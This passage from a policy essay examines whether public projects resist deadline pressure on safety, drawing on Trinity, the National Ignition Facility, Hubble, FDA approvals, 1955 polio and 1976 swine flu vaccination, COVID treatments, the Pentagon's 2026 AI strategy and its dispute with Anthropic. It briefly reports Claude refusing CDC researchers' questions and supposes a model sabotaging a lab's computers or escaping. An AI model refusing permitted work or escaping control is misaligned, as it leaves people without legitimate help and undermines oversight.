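The timing also resembles that of OpenAI's pauses in 2026, since both organisations became more careful after a publicly visible accident. CERN's restraint lasted far longer, but CERN knew what the defect was and how to repair it, so it could say exactly when it would be safe to speed up.

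### Trinity and the Potsdam conference

Diplomacy set the deadline for the first nuclear explosion. In 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, planned to test its plutonium design in the New Mexico desert on 4 July. Delays in casting the bomb's explosive lenses made that impossible, according to SAH Archipedia. Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, forecast the best weather for 18 to 21 July and the second best for 12 to 14 July, according to CNM's *Testing the Bomb*. The project chose 16 July, outside both periods. President Truman was about to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam, near Berlin, and his officials wanted him to know by then whether the bomb worked.

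The weather mattered because the wind would determine where the radioactive fallout landed. Estimates of the explosion's size varied widely. A wind towards the northeast would carry the fallout over the emptiest ranch land. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that the wind direction had to be right to within a few degrees, and that the city he worried about most was Amarillo, 300 miles away. He also feared that rain would ruin the electrical connections. Yet he was "extremely anxious to have the test carried off on schedule", as he wrote in a passage of his memoir reproduced in *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb*. He knew that a successful test would affect the ultimatum the Allies were to send Japan from Potsdam, and he thought that each day's delay might prolong the war.

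Storms arrived on the night of the test. The team waited an hour and a half for them to pass, then successfully fired the bomb at 5.30 in the morning. Fallout reached ranches and small settlements. The army had not warned the people living there, and it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded.

If Groves was right about the war, a few days' delay could have led to far more deaths than the fallout did. The decision was still a safety shortcut, because officials accepted worse weather to meet a date and imposed the extra risk on people who knew nothing about it. Germany, the rival that had driven the project in its early years, had surrendered in May, but the project remained urgent because its leaders now had another use for the bomb. This precedent gives reason to doubt that a state AI project would slow down once it had a secure lead.

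### The 2012 ignition date

The National Ignition Facility fires giant lasers at tiny capsules of hydrogen to make the atoms fuse. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and helps maintain the country's warheads. Schneier and Sanders want AI research to move to something like a national laboratory under Congress, and the facility's history shows how one such laboratory dealt with a promise it couldn't keep.

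Construction of the National Ignition Facility began in 1995 and was expected to cost $1.1 billion and end in 2002. The laboratory finished in 2009 at a cost of $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012). Its next goal was to achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the laser delivers, by 30 September 2012, the last day of the government's financial year. *NIF responds to fusion 'deadline' expiry* (2012) attributes the "arbitrary" date to Congress, while Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016) calls it self-imposed and "absurdly ambitious". Both may be partly right, since the programme drew up a schedule and Congress then held it to the dates. A congressional committee ordered that a missed deadline be followed by a report on the scientific obstacles, the revised schedule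 and the effect on the weapons programme.

The laboratory missed the date. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* reports that Chris Deeney, an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory, said the schedule was based on the assumption that the computer simulations of the capsules were a good guide. The simulations proved to be a poor one. About 120 scientists had met that May to work out what the programme didn't understand, according to NNSA's Quintenz (2012). After the deadline passed, NNSA proposed a further three years, mainly to study the physics. This order suggests that the programme had spent too much time trying for ignition and too little finding out why its attempts failed, although each failure presumably taught it something.

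This deadline damaged the research and the laboratory's reputation, though no one appears to have skipped a safety test to meet it. Scientific American reported plans to cut the share of the facility's time devoted to ignition from 80 to 50 percent and to give NNSA a larger role. By 2016, according to AIP, NNSA was asking whether the facility could reach ignition at all in its existing form, rather than when it would. The laboratory succeeded in December 2022, ten years late.

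Congress had kept paying throughout. Few AI investors would wait ten years for a promised result, so this case supports the idea that a public funder can be more patient than a private one. But the laboratory's managers could not have known in 2012 that Congress would be so patient. A public AI laboratory might promise a capability by a certain year to win its first budget, and then face pressure much like that of a launch date.

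### A mirror with the wrong shape

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and soon found that it could not focus properly. An investigating board under Lew Allen, director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the fault to 1981, when a private contractor, Perkin-Elmer, was polishing the main mirror. The company checked the mirror's shape with a reflective null corrector, a set of optics that shows a uniform pattern when the shape is correct. Someone had assembled it with a gap that was off by about a millimetre (Los Angeles Times, 1990), so Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror very accurately to the wrong shape.

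Allen, Angel and their fellow board members (1990) describe several warnings in *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report*. Technicians had to alter the null corrector to assemble it, and nobody asked why. Two other instruments gave conflicting results, but the company trusted the null corrector because it was supposed to be more precise. The board members wrote that the data "was not recognized and fully investigated at the time", and Allen said that senior staff had dismissed it as the product of faulty test equipment (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

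A University of Arizona summary (2016) of the report on the Hubble telescope's optical flaw lists competitive, organisational, cost and schedule pressures among the reasons that qualified reviewers never saw all the test results. Relying on one measurement method made the problem worse. *Hubble* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) criticised NASA for not properly testing the telescope's two mirrors before launching the $1.5 billion instrument. Astronauts fixed the flaw in 1993 by installing corrective optics.

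This case is less clearly public than the others. NASA had no customers, but Perkin-Elmer was a commercial contractor, and Hart and colleagues' model predicts that a contractor will economise on work the contract can't specify. The owner's motives matter less if the contractor sees an awkward result first and decides what to do with it.

More time does not automatically mean more testing. NASA planned to launch Hubble in 1986 but grounded its shuttles that year after the Challenger disaster. The finished telescope stayed on the ground for about four more years, and nobody used that time to recheck the old measurements of its mirror. Delaying an AI release by six weeks, or by 90 days, improves safety only if someone has the job of finding faults and the authority to act on them.

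### What stood in for profit

Each project had some reward that depended on speed, and the people who stood to gain it did not always bear the risk:

| Project | What stood in for profit | Who bore the harm | Who could object beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | The president's position at a summit | Residents downwind | Staff bound by secrecy |
| Ignition campaign | The next budget vote | The laboratory and taxpayers | Outside scientists and Congress |
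| Hubble mirror | Staying within cost and schedule | NASA and astronomers | A few reviewers with partial data |
| LHC | A discovery, a prize and public attention | CERN | CERN's engineers and outside physicists |

CERN would have destroyed its own machine if it had restarted too fast, so it had a self-interested reason to be cautious. Groves imposed much of the risk of Trinity on strangers. Both projects were public, so this difference probably explains more about the two decisions than public ownership does. A state AI laboratory could be in either position. If a model sabotaged the laboratory's own computers, the directors would have good reason to slow down, but a model that escaped or helped a criminal would mostly hurt other people.

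The cases also differed in openness, which mostly helped after something had gone wrong. CERN published two reports within three months of the accident and made the talks from its follow-up workshop public, and Rossi could criticise his employer in print. The physicists who designed the next run could therefore use the evidence. The Hubble inquiry was equally frank but came nine years too late to save the mirror, because the people who could have understood the measurements had never seen them. Almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project knew about the Trinity test beforehand, so almost nobody outside it could question the date. A civilian AI laboratory might adopt CERN's habits, but one founded by a government to stay ahead of a foreign rival would need to keep secrets, so its staff would probably have less freedom to object than OpenAI's former employees have had.

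Four cases can't show how often public projects hurry. People remember these because something broke, a famous date passed or history changed, while laboratories that postponed a test until they were ready left little to write about. The haste may be unrepresentative, and so may CERN's restraint, which is well known because it ended in the discovery of the Higgs boson. Public servants outside physics also work to deadlines, including those at health agencies who approve drugs in emergencies.

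The failures were also easier to recover from than some AI failures would be. CERN's engineers could count the damaged magnets in the tunnel and fetch spares, while an AI system that copied itself would be harder to contain. The engineers also understood superconductivity well enough to identify the problem quickly and to say at what current the remaining joints would be safe, whereas no AI developer, public or private, can yet give an equivalent figure for a frontier model.

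## Public health agencies approving products in emergencies

Medicines agencies regularly decide whether something is safe enough to release, so they have made many more of these decisions than the physics laboratories have, enough to analyze statistically. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sells nothing, and its reviewers earn the same salary whether they approve or reject a drug. If sales were the main cause of haste, the reviewers' decisions would not depend on the calendar.

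### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for quicker decisions. By 2008 the agency had promised to decide on 90 percent of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half of what it spent on reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

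In March of that year, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had more safety problems. Of these drugs, 14 percent left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious, compared with 3 percent of the others. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

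The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too. His corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change the result considerably.

The dispute continued after Carpenter published a larger analysis with other colleagues in 2012. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, replied with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said that the 2012 analysis contained errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that after correction the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". But *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that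 those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety problems of the others, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 3.1. Some of these drugs were probably also in Carpenter's sample, so the study is only partly an independent test.

The same study found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of problems. A review may be quick because the evidence is clear, while a doubtful drug takes reviewers until the deadline. The drugs approved at the last moment may therefore have been riskier from the start, which would explain Carpenter's result without deadline pressure being the cause.

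Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this difficulty by studying dates that were not legal deadlines. December accounted for 15 percent of American approvals and 21 percent of the European and Asian approvals in their sample, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. The FDA counts its output by a fiscal year ending in September, so an annual quota can't explain the December surge.

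Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reported hospitalisations and deaths, even when Cohen and colleagues compared drugs for the same disease. The December drugs were no more chemically novel than others, and companies did not appear to time their applications for December. The surge was largest in years when the agency had approved few drugs earlier in the year, and the drugs from those Decembers had the most adverse effects. The researchers think reviewers want to finish pending reviews, and that they lean towards approval because everyone can see how many drugs an agency approves, while harm may take years to appear.

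Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried approvals lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, a rough calculation from incomplete reports. They also note that hurrying could do good overall if regulators are normally too cautious, since patients benefit from getting drugs sooner. Even so, there would be no good reason to apply the laxer standard only in December. The finding matters for the public-mission claim because these agencies had no product to launch and their staff seem to have created their own deadlines.

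### The polio vaccine of April 1955

On 12 April 1955, researchers in Michigan announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a large trial. The same day, advisers met the head of the government's vaccine laboratory and unanimously recommended a licence, and the health secretary licensed six manufacturers. The first batches went out that day and the next.

A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, had ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres of vaccine the previous August to keep the factories running. The government's laboratory had been reviewing batches since January so that children could have the vaccine by summer, when polio was at its worst. Parents were desperate for it, and reporters from around the world were in the room.

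Safety checks on the polio vaccine were weaker in 1955 than during the 1954 trial. In 1954, three laboratories, including the government's, tested each batch before any child received it. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six batches failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers'. The organisers postponed the trial by four weeks. In 1955 the government released most batches after reading the manufacturers' paperwork. It had finished its own tissue tests on about half of them and its monkey tests on six.

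The paperwork covered only the batches that a company wanted to sell and left out those that had failed, so officials could not see how often the process for killing the virus went wrong. An AI regulator that read only the test results a developer chose to submit would likewise be unable to see how often tests had failed.

From August to November 1954, the government scientist Bernice Eddy tested six samples of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, and three of them paralysed her monkeys. She told her superior, William Workman, but he never told the licensing committee, according to The Washington Post's *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955* (2020), which draws on a history by the vaccine scientist Paul Offit.

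By 26 April, officials knew of six children who had fallen ill after receiving Cutter's vaccine, and the next day Cutter recalled it at the government's request. Within a month of injection, 17 in every 100,000 people given Cutter's vaccine developed polio, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 for the other manufacturers. In most of the paralysed children, paralysis began in the injected limb. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* puts the final toll at 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, counting relatives and neighbours who caught the virus.

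Time's *Cutter Verdict* reports that the official inquiry blamed "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests, and that the surgeon general said his investigators had found no evidence of deliberate short cuts at Cutter. Commercial carelessness therefore doesn't explain this well. Haste was part of the cause, because officials had dropped the triple testing that had caught bad batches a year earlier. But Eddy's result was already five months old at licensing, so a later licence would have helped only if someone had passed the result on.

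The government responded quickly and thoroughly. It suspended vaccination nationwide on 7 May, inspected the factories one by one, made its standards legally binding and set up a permanent technical committee. Most of the vaccine was sound and polio was a terrible disease, so a year's delay might well have paralysed more children than Cutter's vaccine did. But keeping the triple testing would probably have taken only weeks.

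### Vaccinating against an epidemic that never came

In February 1976, a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. On 10 March, the government's standing advisory committee on vaccines recommended immunising the whole population. Three days later, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) put the proposal to the health secretary in a memo, arguing that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

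*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes how President Gerald Ford, who faced an election that November, called in well-known scientists, accepted the CDC's vaccination plan and announced it to the press with Jonas Salk beside him. One reason for the urgency was that manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months.

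Making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions. One member of the advisory committee wanted to stockpile it until the virus appeared elsewhere, which is much like withholding a finished AI model. Most experts thought an epidemic would spread faster than anyone could distribute the doses. Edwin Kilbourne, who advised both the CDC and Ford, still defended immediate vaccination many years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But officials watched the Southern Hemisphere through its winter, found no outbreak, and still began vaccinating that autumn.

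The campaign immunised 45 million people in ten weeks. A system the CDC had set up to look for side effects found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Early figures suggested that the disease was about seven times as common among the vaccinated, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix when officials stopped the campaign on 16 December.

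David Sencer was director of the CDC at the time, and the next administration dismissed him over the affair, so he had good reason to defend the original decision. Sencer and Millar defend it, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, but they concede that a programme becomes harder to change or stop once it is a president's initiative. Richard Krause, who ran the government's infectious disease institute and supported the campaign, was less sure. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), he writes that officials may have acted too soon on swine flu and too slowly on AIDS five years later. If an agency had learned only to act more slowly after swine flu, its response to AIDS would have been worse.

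### Two treatments for COVID-19

American law lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product in an emergency if it may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. This standard is much lower than the one for normal approval. On 28 March 2020, the agency used this power to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. President Trump had been praising the drug in public for over a week. The evidence was mainly laboratory experiments and small studies, including a French study of 36 patients that did not assign treatment at random.

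Rick Bright, who directed the federal office that requested the authorisation, later filed a whistleblower complaint. He said that political appointees had pressed him to make hydroxychloroquine widely available and that limiting it to hospitals was a compromise. In early June, a British trial with more than 4,600 patients found that the drug did not reduce deaths. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, citing the lack of benefit and the danger to patients' hearts. The British trial was publicly funded, so the evidence against the drug also came from the public sector.

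Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered, followed in August. Senior scientists at the National Institutes of Health had urged the FDA to wait for better evidence. On 22 August, Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying treatments and vaccines until after the election. The agency authorised plasma the next day, the day before the Republican convention began.

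Tens of thousands of patients had already received plasma through a national programme that had no untreated group for comparison. Patients who got plasma early, or with more antibodies in it, had died less often than other recipients. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, announced that plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients. That figure was the relative difference in death rates between groups of recipients, and the absolute difference was only a few percentage points. Hahn admitted the error a day later. When the British researchers ran a controlled trial, 24 percent of patients died whether or not they had received plasma.

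Plasma seems to have done little direct harm, but offering it outside trials made it harder to learn whether it worked. Similarly, if a government released an AI model to the public before a planned comparison of its safeguards was complete, it could be harder to learn how well those safeguards worked.

### The vaccine that had to wait

Six weeks after the plasma announcement, the FDA, under the same commissioner, refused to rush vaccines. It wanted vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency use. Side effects linked to vaccines usually begin within six weeks, as most of the Guillain-Barré cases had in 1976. The rule made authorisation before the election on 3 November practically impossible. Trump said in September that the White House might not approve the rule, and his staff held it up for about two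 weeks.

On 6 October, the FDA included the two-month standard in briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers, who were to meet in public later that month. The White House cleared the guidance later that day, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

Hahn could rely on people whom the president could not easily overrule. Peter Marks, the career official in charge of vaccines, had said in August that he would resign rather than authorise one that had not been shown to be safe and effective. Eight of the agency's senior career officials then promised in a newspaper article to follow the science. Because the advisers met in public, anyone who lowered the standard would have to explain why. Smith, Hinman and Pickering (2014), in *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, note that in 1955 the government assembled its vaccine advisers only when it needed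 them. A standing committee does not guarantee a sound decision, however, since one had backed the swine flu campaign almost unanimously.

The companies supported the FDA too. On 8 September, the heads of nine vaccine developers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to apply for authorisation only after large trials had shown that their products were safe and effective. The pledge served their commercial interests, because companies would struggle to sell a vaccine that people thought had been rushed for an election. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they would take a vaccine fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September. The profit motive favoured caution while the political motive favoured speed, the reverse of what the public-mission claim predicts. The case also fits the conditions Askell and colleagues set out, because customers cared about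 safety and companies expected to deal with the same regulator for decades.

The two-month rule probably led to some deaths by delaying authorisation. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was highly effective, applied on 20 November once it had the safety data, and received authorisation on 11 December, nine days after Britain had authorised the same vaccine. By then, more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. The first doses were scarce and took weeks to work, so the delay led to far fewer deaths than the daily toll suggests. If the FDA was right, waiting gave it a better chance of detecting a serious side effect before millions of people were exposed, and made more people willing to be vaccinated.

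An agency can estimate the harm from approving a vaccine early and the harm from waiting because it knows when side effects usually appear and how fast the disease kills. Nobody has comparable records from which to derive the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants developers to wait before using a new model in AI research. The harm from waiting is equally uncertain. A model that could speed up the search for medicines might save lives if it were released sooner, so a public developer could not assume that withholding it was safe.

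### Judging one's own product

In 1955 and in the autumn of 2020, government scientists judged vaccines that private companies had made. A state AI developer would judge its own work, or another part of the same government would judge it. The hydroxychloroquine and plasma decisions come closer to that arrangement because offices of the federal health department, which includes the FDA, had requested both authorisations. In 1976 the government bought and promoted the swine flu vaccine, and it accepted liability for injuries after the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine without that protection. Krause recalls that the head of the Bureau of Biologics, which licensed vaccines, frequently talked with Sencer throughout the planning.

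In these cases, the government was less careful when it was the sponsor, though a few emergencies can't establish a rule. The companies' vaccines also had much stronger evidence by the time the FDA had to decide. The Cutter disaster shows that a manufacturer and a regulator can both fail even when they are separate, and the CDC stopped its own swine flu campaign after its monitoring found a problem.

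Russia's health ministry registered the Sputnik V vaccine, developed by the state-owned Gamaleya Institute, on 11 August 2020 after trials in 76 people. Vladimir Putin announced the registration himself, and the large trial came afterwards. A later report from that trial put the vaccine's efficacy at about 92 percent, so the decision appears to have turned out well, but nobody could have known this when Putin made the announcement.

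Self-approval gives the approver more information. The officials who licensed Cutter's vaccine never saw the records of failed batches, whereas a state laboratory would have records of all its own failures and could show them to an independent safety office. But Eddy worked for the government and her results still didn't reach the people who needed them, so the safety office would need the right to inspect those records itself. It would also need its own budget and a head whom the laboratory's minister could not dismiss. Even then, it might be more lenient with a public laboratory than with a company, as American pollution regulators seem to be with public facilities. In 2025, the FDA gave its own reviewers an AI tool on a timetable that its commissioner had set.

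In September 2020, vaccine makers pledged not to seek authorisation until large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. This protection would be the hardest to reproduce in a state laboratory. The FDA cannot authorise a vaccine until someone applies, and the president could not order Pfizer to apply early, but he could have replaced the director of a state vaccine laboratory with someone who would apply early.

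## Governments putting AI into use under their own deadlines

Health agencies mostly judge products that companies bring to them. A government that adopts AI for its own work is closer to a public developer, because it sets its own deadline and decides how much testing is enough.

### Thirty days after release

The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. On 9 January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the whole department. The Department of War (2026) wants the latest commercial models in use "within 30 days of public release" and will make suppliers' ability to meet that target a primary criterion in future purchases. Hegseth called military AI a race and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not say how imperfect alignment would have to be to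 justify slowing down.

He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. The department had nothing to sell, yet three of the four commercial incentives have fairly close equivalents in his orders:

| Commercial incentive | Nearest equivalent in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Product launch cycle | New models in use within 30 days, and first demonstrations of seven leading projects within six months |
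| Engagement metrics | Usage, along with effect on missions, largely decides a system's future funding |
| Investor expectations | Monthly progress reports to senior officials, with many projects ranked by speed and impact |
| Revenue targets | None |

The usage figures are the most surprising of these. A programme manager who loses funding when few soldiers use a chatbot has much the same reason as a company to make it pleasant to use.

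The 30-day target starts after the developer has finished its own tests, so it doesn't shorten them. But companies test mainly for ordinary customers, and the military has to find out how a model behaves with classified data and during operations. It has one month to do those checks and install the model.

According to Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defends the hurry by saying that the department has historically used too little AI. Soldiers can die because they lack a useful system, just as patients can die waiting for a vaccine. Hegseth's reasoning also fits what the economic models predict for a state that fears a rival more than an accident. However, his memorandum only shows what he ordered, and the department's units may have been slower and more careful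 than he wanted.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what went wrong is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the defence department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery.

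In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI would make possible. Hegseth's January memorandum then required "any lawful use" wording in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

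Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Spencer Ackerman wants a president to use the same Act to take AI away from its owners for the public's benefit, whereas Hegseth threatened to use it to reduce safeguards.

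Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

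In this case the customer was the government, and Anthropic gave up business to keep a restriction. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", although a company suing for relief has reason to emphasise its losses. Anthropic may also have gained goodwill among other customers and recruits. Competition weakened its position, because Hegseth could point to many other vendors who had never raised these concerns.

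### Who should decide on lawful use

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, expands on this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a vendor able to withhold or limit critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

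This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but can't remove Anthropic's founders. Many people may like the two restrictions Anthropic chose, but another supplier could impose its own views on which wars are just. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. No commander would want to wait for that call. Hart and colleagues favoured public armed forces for a similar reason.

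The government's argument clearly justifies finding another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed and Amodei offered to help with, but it doesn't show that every lawful use is safe. A legal weapon can still be unreliable, and the developer may know more than the buyer about how its model fails. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on these technical grounds. Its objection to surveillance was more political, and the government's case is stronger there because updating the law is Congress's job. Until Congress acts, though, the officials telling the company to trust the law also want to use the gap in it.

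### Two laws, two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that one law concerns sabotage by an "adversary" while the other covers "any person". The courts reached opposite results:

| | Military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
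|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was the designation punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract, which seems inconsistent with suspecting sabotage. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

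The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later resolved the problem. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

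At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both sides were relying on that unpredictability, the government because it feared that Claude might refuse to act in battle, and Anthropic because it feared that Claude might act wrongly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield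 management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). His description of the terms is broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

### Whether a state laboratory could have refused

Anthropic won in California largely because the Constitution protects a private company's speech. Lin explained that the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways it could not restrict the public's. The director of a national laboratory who publicly opposed an order to prepare a model for autonomous weapons would therefore have weaker legal protection than Amodei had. Scientists could resign, as OpenAI's have done, but under a state monopoly there would be no other domestic frontier developer to hire them.

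Private ownership did not win the dispute for Anthropic either. The department could buy from Anthropic's rivals, and one designation still stands. But because the company refused, the two uses became public and officials had to defend their demands before judges. An argument inside a classified laboratory might have produced neither result.

### An assistant for drug reviewers

The FDA also set itself a deadline, though it faced no foreign rival. In May 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that every part of the agency would be using a generative AI tool by 30 June. The agency launched the tool, called Elsa, on 2 June, and Makary said it was ahead of schedule and under budget. Staff could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code.

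In July CNN reported complaints from FDA employees, three of whom said Elsa had cited studies that did not exist or misrepresented real ones. One said anything a reviewer had no time to check was unreliable. Makary replied that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that nobody had to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models do.

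Walsh was right that other models share this fault, so four more weeks would not have cured it. The extra time might have let the agency train its staff or make the tool link each claim to a real document. Making the tool optional gives some protection, but it leaves the checking to reviewers who are often short of time. Officials facing a deadline would presumably be the most tempted to trust an unchecked summary, and drugs approved in a rush already seem to have more safety problems. CNN's sources said Elsa was still of little use for reviewing drugs because it lacked access to many of the companies' documents, which limited the harm it could do. They did not claim that an invented study had led to a bad approval.

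### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform and train scientific models on it. The order, which launched the Genesis Mission, is the closest American policy has come to the national laboratory Schneier and Sanders want, though its purpose is scientific research rather than general-purpose AI. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 research challenges, 90 to list its computing resources, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review its robotic laboratories. It was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

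Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed agreements to take part by mid-December. The order gave the department 60 days to submit a list of challenges to the White House, but did not require it to publish the list by then. The department published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, about three weeks after the 60 days ended. These deadlines are less demanding than Hegseth's. A modest demonstration would meet the last one, and a late list of research topics endangers nobody. The order calls for cybersecurity measures but sets no deadline for testing whether the models are safe.

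The platform also gained a military user within seven weeks, because Hegseth's January memorandum commits his department to supporting and using it. A public laboratory can officially keep its civilian mission while other parts of the government use its work. Reliance on companies also drew the Energy Department into the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In March the department's National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

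### Governments that stopped

Some public bodies have paused their use of AI tools or decided to drop them. In September 2023 the US Space Force temporarily barred its staff from using web-based generative AI tools with government data, because it had not settled how to keep that data secure. Oregon's child-welfare agency decided in 2022 to drop an algorithm that helped staff choose which families to investigate, soon after the Associated Press reported racial disparities in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. In January 2026 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would close a city chatbot. Reporters had found almost two years earlier that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law, but the previous mayor had kept it running. Mamdani presented the closure partly as a way to save money.

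Of the three cases, the Space Force's decision best supports the public-mission claim, because a military service with rivals gave up a useful tool before any known accident. The other two resemble the companies' pauses, which mostly came after a failure had become public. The New York decision also depended on a new mayor who had no stake in the project.

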